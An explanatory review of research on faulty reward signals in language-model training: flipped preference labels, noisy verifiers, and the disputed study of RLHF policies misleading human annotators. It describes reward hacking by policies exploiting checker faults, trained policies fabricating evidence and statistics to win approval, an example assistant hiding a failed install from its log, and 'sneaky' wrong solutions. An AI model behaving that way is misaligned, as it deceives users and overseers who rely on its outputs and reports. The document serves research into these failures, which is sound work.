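Developers usually test a reward model by how often it scores the better of two answers higher. In the table, the reward model with the blind spot does better on this test. It scores a random right answer above a random wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 76% for the model with random error. But when each model picks the highest-scoring of 16 samples, the one with the blind spot picks a right answer about half as often as the other. The accuracy test weights each wrong answer by how common it is before selection, whereas selection favors the wrong answers with the highest scores.

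Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train separate copies of the same language model. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model picked correct answers slightly more often on average than the 7-billion version (63% against 60%). Yet people rated the copy trained with the larger reward model lower, at 1,173 points against 1,204, a difference well outside the margin of error. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with the ratings of the trained copies.

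A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted those ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area. This fits the arithmetic above, but the evidence is limited to nine reward models and one base model. The copies also learned from a fixed set of answers, which gives a policy fewer chances to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

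Gupta and Joshi conclude that accuracy measured before training predicts only roughly whether training will help. In one study they review, AI judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse, while those with at least 92% improved it. In another, a much more accurate answer checker added only 0.8 points when used as a reward.

Labeling accuracy also changes as the policy changes. One AI judge, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

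### Flipping preference labels on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested how flipped labels affect a trained system. They trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its judgements as the truth. A smaller language model wrote pairs of summaries or chat answers, the large model labelled them, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. They then trained the small model on these labels with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used the large reward model again to measure how often the trained model beat the untrained version.

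They corrupted the labels in three ways:

- flipping each one with a fixed probability
- flipping labels more often when the two answers had similar scores
- adding random error to each answer's score before comparing them

At the same overall rate, all three types of noise did about the same harm. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still won more than half the time, but at 50%, training made the model worse.

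The formula roughly predicts this pattern. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% reduces the factor 1 − 2ε by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, while raising it from 40% to 50% reduces the factor from 0.2 to 0.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the rate of noise matters but its type doesn't. Their evidence supports this only for random errors, because none of the three methods favours a particular style of answer. The experiment didn't test errors that favour fluent but wrong solutions. The models were also small by today's standards, and neither task involved mathematics.

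*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with error-free labels calculated from a formula for the task. The policies controlled a simulated two-legged figure that had to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of video clips. One reward model was trained on their majority label, and another on the label from the formula.

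Human labels and the formula's labels led to nearly identical performance, even where they often disagreed, until the last round of labels, 190,000 steps into a run of 500,000. In the first round, the human labels worked better. After the last round, the policies trained on human labels fell behind. On the standing task they averaged 61% of the performance of a policy trained directly on the task's own reward, while policies trained on the formula's labels averaged 96%. One policy that people had trained to walk was running instead. By then both clips in a pair often looked nearly right, and people found it harder to say which was better.

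Keeping only pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully improve the policies. Results from simulated walking may not carry over to written reasoning, but developers of reasoning models face a similar difficulty, because annotators must judge smaller differences as the policy improves.

### Faulty rewards for reasoning models

Most experiments on reasoning use answer keys instead of preference labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Researchers can control the errors exactly in this setup, and the mathematics is closely related to that of learning from preferences, although there is no reward model of human preferences.

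A checker can accept wrong answers, at a false-positive rate, or reject right ones, at a false-negative rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models noisy rewards with these two rates. If errors don't otherwise depend on the answer, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

When both rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for preference labels. The theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on programming matched these predictions, although false positives did somewhat more harm than false negatives at the same J.

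Training can tolerate a great deal of random error, but how much seems to depend on the model. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Their Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri and colleagues (2025) also flipped rewards at random and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

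Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still dispute the cause. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

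Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that the claims of robustness are wrong. They examined the labels that *Spurious Rewards* had treated as entirely incorrect, which were model answers marked wrong, and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. After they removed the correct answers, training on only wrong labels gave 9% lower accuracy on MATH-500 than training on clean labels, and did no better than rewarding the model for putting its answer in a box.

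These errors are systematic and match mistakes that the model already tends to make. The model therefore earned 149% more reward on wrong labels than on correct ones, and training reinforced its mistakes. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5% when a tenth were wrong and by 9.8% when all were wrong.

Zhu and Kang also tested real errors made by human annotators. BIRD is a public dataset in which people wrote database queries to answer questions in ordinary language. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples by hand, with one person correcting each query and another verifying the correction, and found errors in 372 (62%). Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

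This loss is substantial, but surprisingly small for a dataset in which most of the labels had errors. Researchers choose between "destructive" and "robust" partly because they had different expectations for the same results.

How much noise a model tolerates also depends on what it learned before. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted different shares of the answer labels. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with noisy labels. Llama models got worse in mathematics once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on unfamiliar graph problems. Llama's rewards during training were about the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them. The researchers also found that Llama models often reached right answers through steps that did not support them. Training a Llama model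 on written-out reasoning first enabled it to learn from noisy rewards.

### One word in the answer

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of random and systematic error. The researchers trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer, and added faults to the checker one at a time.

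Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mainly delayed learning, as did most systematic false negatives. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other model, OLMo, learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words.

Systematic false positives did lasting harm, but how much depended on the checker's fault. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word and mostly continued to reason correctly, but its accuracy stopped rising at 64%. When the checker accepted "python" instead, the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% with a correct checker.

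To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues used the true reward to calculate whether answers containing a phrase were better or worse than average before training. Rewarding a common phrase leads to a plateau if the phrase tends to appear in good answers, and to collapse if it tends to appear in bad ones. Rare phrases that appear in bad answers tend to die out before the model can exploit them.

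Another of their tests shows that a checker that makes fewer errors can do more harm. One checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true value. A second accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer errors at the start. Training with the second went worse, probably because it steadily pushed the model's answers in one direction.

The checkers in this study had artificial faults, but similar failures occur with real AI judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

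These results suggest that training a reward model on human labels that favor confident openings might only limit progress, while training it on labels that favor a style associated with bad reasoning could undo progress. The share of false labels alone is not enough to tell which will happen.

### How many labels are false?

Estimates for public datasets vary enormously. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that a trained classifier confidently contradicts, and divided the number of flagged items by the total:

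| Dataset | Who labelled it | Items | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These figures measure how often labels conflict with the classifier, not how often they are false. The 47.8% figure for SHP can't be a rate of random errors. If it were, even a perfect reward model would disagree with 47.8% of the labels, but Gao and colleagues cite a reward model that disagreed with only 26.3%. Many of the flagged labels probably reflect differences of taste, or choices that the classifier couldn't predict.

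A low estimate of the error rate can be just as misleading. If annotators consistently prefer fluent wrong solutions, the classifier learns the same preference, so it accepts the false labels and flags the few correct ones as errors.

Comparisons with other people's judgements avoid some of these problems. Gao and colleagues collect estimates of 19% to 37% for human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. For reasoning, Gupta and Joshi cite the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, which estimates that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. Zhu and Kang's figure of 62% for BIRD is the most convincing, because they found and corrected each error. They checked only 600 examples, and each one required at least two people.

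### Correcting for a known flip rate

If ε is known, developers can build it into the loss. The ordinary loss compares each label with the probability that the better answer wins. The corrected one compares it with the probability that the better answer wins *after* flips:

−log[(1 − 2ε) σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) + ε]

In the first example, a gap of 2 now gives a predicted probability of 0.729, matching the observed rate, so training recovers the true gap instead of 0.99. The correction also limits the influence of individual false labels. With ε = 0.2, a label can add at most −ln(0.2), or 1.61, to the loss, however strongly the scores contradict it, whereas the ordinary loss has no upper limit.

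Developers could estimate ε by having experts rejudge a sample of pairs. Preference labels suit this approach because they allow only two verdicts. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that methods based on flip rates work poorly for answer keys, since a wrong key could contain almost anything.

The correction fails if errors follow a pattern. Suppose a developer measures an average flip rate of 20% and applies it to the fluent wrong solutions, where the real rate is 60%. The observed probability of 0.424 then gives a corrected probability of (0.424 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.373. The learned gap goes from −0.31 to −0.52, so the reward model prefers the wrong solution more strongly than without the correction.

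Correcting for label errors has had mixed results in experiments with reasoning models. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second checker. With real checkers, their correction improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang tested the same correction on labels taken from the model's own mistakes and found no consistent benefit, even when they supplied the true error rates. It also failed on the human errors in BIRD.

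### Leaving out labels that don't fit

Pan and colleagues designed their method for error rates that vary from item to item. It borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. Their reward model learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. Training repeats these steps:

1. A fixed language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar lists.
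2. The reward model predicts a score for every item.
3. The program calculates the cost of matching each human label with each prediction. The cost is low if the two items are similar and the label agrees with the score.
4. It finds the cheapest set of matches that covers only a fraction κ of the data, and leaves the rest unmatched.
5. The reward model learns from the matched labels only.

The researchers set κ to 1 minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates. Suppose ten very similar solutions to the dice problem all add the two chances, and annotators label nine bad and one good. The "good" label is hard to match because the predictions for similar solutions are all low. With κ = 0.9, the program leaves that label out.

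They tested the method on three of the datasets in the table after flipping 20% of the training labels. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.063 with the method and 0.083 without it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the method cut the error by about a third, to 0.057. Correcting for the flip rate helped much less, leaving errors of 0.080 and 0.083, respectively. Policies trained with the new reward models also did somewhat better on safety tests. But the researchers set the flip rates in advance and didn't make errors more likely for persuasive answers, so the test doesn't show that the method can handle the kind of error that motivated it. None of the datasets focuses on reasoning, either.

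They acknowledge that the method assumes true labels are more consistent than false ones, and that errors which imitate a genuine pattern may defeat it. If the annotators had been fooled by seven of the ten dice solutions, the three correct labels would be the hardest to fit consistently with the rest, and with κ = 0.7 the program would leave out exactly those three.

Detecting such errors takes information from outside the labels. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the rewarded pattern but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

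## A disputed experiment: does training on human approval make errors harder to catch?

In most experiments on flipped labels, researchers introduced the errors themselves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead asked people to judge answers from policies before and after training. They approved far more of the wrong answers that came from the trained policies. Other researchers later found serious problems in the training setup, so the cause of the increase is now disputed.

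### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that an answer can earn:

- The true reward depends on whether the answer is correct.
- The human reward depends on whether an annotator with limited time judges it correct.
- The training reward is a cheap automatic imitation of the human reward, usually a reward model.

The researchers suspected that a policy that learned to exploit annotators' weaknesses through the reward model would also fool annotators who took no part in the training. This would be worse than a policy exploiting a quirk of the reward model, because people would notice and reject the bad answers that came from such a quirk.

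The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy, built on Llama-2-7B, had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it separately against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult problems with an average of 34 tests each. Because the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, they studied how annotators check programs. The annotators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest APPS tests. This reward correlated at 0.59 with annotators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between annotators.

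For the final evaluation, 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per reading question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the trained policy. The researchers had dropped 10 of the original 45 readers and 10 of the original 20 programmers after a practice round.

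### Approval rose without correctness

Training hardly changed how often the policies were right, but it changed the annotators' verdicts considerably:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Annotators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
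| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column shows the false-positive rate before and after training. It includes only questions that the policy got wrong both times, so the two rates are for wrong answers to the same questions.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Annotators must have rejected many right answers as well as approving wrong ones. The rate may be this high partly because the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

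Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of annotators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible annotators don't explain the results. Annotators also didn't put less effort into checking the trained policy's programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten annotators and the p-value was 0.049.

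The untrained reading policy also invented evidence, but it often wrote nonsense or argued for both answers at once. The trained policy argued only for the answer it had chosen, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated economic figures, and an annotator replied that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

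The trained programming policy wrote more tangled code, with fewer helper functions, so annotators relied more on tests. For one problem, its program passed every test that an annotator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the annotator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False positives increased much less than with the imitation rewards. On the reading task, the policy's explanations were generally unconvincing, and annotators often chose "not sure". The researchers conclude that flaws in the training reward had led the other policies to exploit human weaknesses.

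### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment. When they read its code, they found that the reading task had been almost impossible (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026).

During training, neither reward model received the story. Each received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so it could score the argument only on whether it sounded right. The policy received the beginning of the story, which the code cut off after about 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set.

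In a repeat of the original training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could seldom find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have distinguished a right answer from a wrong one, so almost the only way left to earn more reward was to make the argument more persuasive.

The reward in the reading experiment may have contained almost no information about correctness. That would be much more extreme than ordinary annotation error, and would limit how far the result generalises.

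The programming setup had milder problems. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### A rerun with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model and made three changes:

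1. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model.
2. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts.
3. They had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to emphasise evidence and distrust unverified quotations.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup it had started at about 52% and ended at about 50%.

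To isolate the effect of the story, they kept the new model and instructions but cut the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the policy needed the story to improve. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had when they repeated the original training. The new model or the new instructions must have stopped the decline, and they didn't test the two separately. This undercuts their summary, which attributes the rising reward and falling accuracy entirely to the missing text.

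The rerun covers one of the three setups. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team had a tight academic budget. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how persuasive the new policy's remaining mistakes are.

A policy can make fewer errors even as annotators catch a smaller share of them. At 49% accuracy, 51 of every 100 answers are wrong, and annotators who approve 46.7% of those accept 24. At 72% accuracy, only 28 are wrong. If annotators approved 70.2% of those, as they did in the original experiment, they would accept 20. Users would get fewer undetected errors, but annotators would catch only 8 of the 28 errors, compared with 27 of the 51 before.

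### The original researchers' reply

A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from the original researchers. They describe the flawed reward models as intrinsic to the design, because they wanted to study training under flawed supervision. They say they never prompted the policy to deceive people, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception.

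They withheld the story from the reward model trained on judgements of arguments to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Earlier studies had also used judges who couldn't read the text. On the shortened stories, they point out that common training software cuts long inputs. They accept that the leading labs may be able to afford training on long texts, but say that many other companies may not. They also concede that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable.

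The point about time is reasonable, but their own annotators had the passage and three minutes to search it. An annotator who can look up even one quotation has more information than a reward model that can't look up any. Chandna and colleagues also note that judges in the earlier work had aids such as a tool that marked genuine quotations. Without that tool, a reward model can't penalise an invented quotation.

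The original paper should also have stated these choices clearly, since it describes its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline. An appendix table lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it. A reader could hardly have worked out from the table what each model saw.

Nobody disputes that the human annotators, who could read the passage or run the program, approved many more wrong answers from the trained policies. The dispute is about why those policies became so persuasive and how large the effect would be under ordinary RLHF. The comparison run, which rewarded true correctness, doesn't settle this. Its reward carried information about right answers that the reward models on the reading task didn't have, so it would have helped whether the problem was human weakness or missing text.

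The programming result has held up better, since even the critics doubt that shortened inputs explain most of it. But its training reward was based on two easy tests, chosen to resemble annotators' habits. The result shows that a policy trained to pass simple checks can get errors past people who rely on them. It doesn't measure how often a reward model trained on developers' preferences would have the same effect.

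### Mathematics in 45 seconds

Errors can become harder to catch even when training doesn't reward the policy for persuading people. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and began to include several ways of solving each problem. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

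The researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions from different models and stages of training, and collected 15,983 judgements after excluding four people who did no better than chance. The judges had 45 seconds per solution, couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper, and each saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones.

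This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' comparison run, where training on correctness had much milder side effects. The time limits may explain part of the difference, because a long, repetitive solution is much harder to check in 45 seconds than in ten minutes. Either way, training against an answer key doesn't by itself keep solutions easy to check.

Kirchner and colleagues tried to fix this by training the policy against a verifier, a much smaller model that learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The policy earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The next verifier learned from both kinds of solution, so the tricks that had fooled the previous one stopped working.

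In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Every multiplication in the later solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

By the end of training, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged the initial model's. The policy's accuracy improved about half as much as it did with training on correctness alone. The researchers call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding it by training one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that is easy to check.

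Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded policies solely for convincing the verifier, which is closer to training on approval. When the verifier was about a thousandth of the policy's size, this could push the policy's accuracy below 20% until the fourth round of training. The verifiers were small language models, so we can't infer from this result how quickly a policy would learn to fool people. In a pilot, ten people became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

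### Annotators who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse mathematically what RLHF does when annotators can't see everything that matters. Their annotators aren't careless. They consider everything that could have produced what they see, estimate how likely each possibility is, and average the values:

perceived value = sum of (believed probability × true value)

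They then choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using perceived values in place of true ones.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software and the annotator sees only a log. If the installation fails, the assistant can either leave the error message in the log or hide it. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden one −6, because the user will waste time discovering it. An empty log could also mean that the assistant never tried to install the program, which is worth 0. If the annotator thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure, its perceived value is

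0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2

The hidden failure therefore looks 3.8 points better than the visible one, and the annotator prefers it with probability σ(3.8), or 98%. An annotator would usually prefer the log with the visible failure only if they thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely. The equivalent in a written solution is leaving out a step that an annotator would reject if they checked it.

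Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF leads to a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must, compared with the best one, make annotators overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), sacrifice real performance to stop annotators from underestimating it (overjustification), or both. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The pedantic AI proofs that irritated First Proof's referees may be a milder version of this.

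The proof assumes unlimited labels, so collecting more won't solve the problem. If two outcomes always look the same to annotators, no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Developers could correct for this if they knew what annotators believe about the things they can't see. In the researchers' toy experiments, this correction produced the best policy in three of four cases. But people's beliefs differ and are hard to measure. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the distortion will be, and Wen and colleagues' experiment leaves that question open.

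Raters are especially likely to see only part of what a model did when developers train on ratings from users. Someone who clicks "thumbs up" in ChatGPT usually hasn't seen the web pages it consulted, and Lang and colleagues note that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such feedback. A developer can give paid annotators the sources, more time and written rules, and can test them against gold labels. Users mostly have none of this, and they may like an answer because it tells them they are right.

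Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people. They doubt only that Wen and colleagues' results reveal much about standard RLHF with annotators. However, user feedback and annotator feedback are hard to separate. Chatbot Arena's voters are users, and one of the disputed reward models learned from their votes. A paid annotator with three minutes for a long passage is also closer to a user than to a careful expert.

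### More recent tests on readers

Some newer studies test parts of this question, but none of those below measures people's errors before and after training a policy on human approval.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well readers, mainly other AI models, can tell right answers from wrong ones when they see a model's reasoning. The readers looked at wrong answers to grade-school problems that had passed an initial check of the answer alone. When they saw the reasoning too, they caught 72% of these errors from a model trained on example solutions, but only 60% after the same model had also been trained on preference pairs. Wen and colleagues reported the same pattern. Here it appeared with no story missing, although the readers weren't human.

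The researchers also asked 19 students to judge answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the difference amounts to about four judgements and shows at most that the reasoning didn't help much. The students didn't compare models before and after preference training.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave hard science and mathematics problems to high-school graduates who mostly couldn't solve them. Each condition had 25 people, and half the AI's answers were wrong. An explanation defending the answer raised acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%. The researchers call such explanations persuasive but not informative.

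Their figures are less bleak than that, because overall accuracy rose slightly with the explanation, from 53.8% to 58.3%. The figures imply that people approved more wrong answers (about 58%, up from 53%) but also more right ones (75%, up from 61%). When explanations argued both for and against the answer, accuracy was 60.4% and people approved about 47% of wrong answers. An annotation interface could easily include such explanations.

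Two studies, by contrast, found that training made models less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, while misleading language became more common. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded newer models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, fabricated claims per conversation rose from about one to more than six. By design, this reward did not depend on whether claims were true. Similarly, the reward models without the story could not check whether claims were true.
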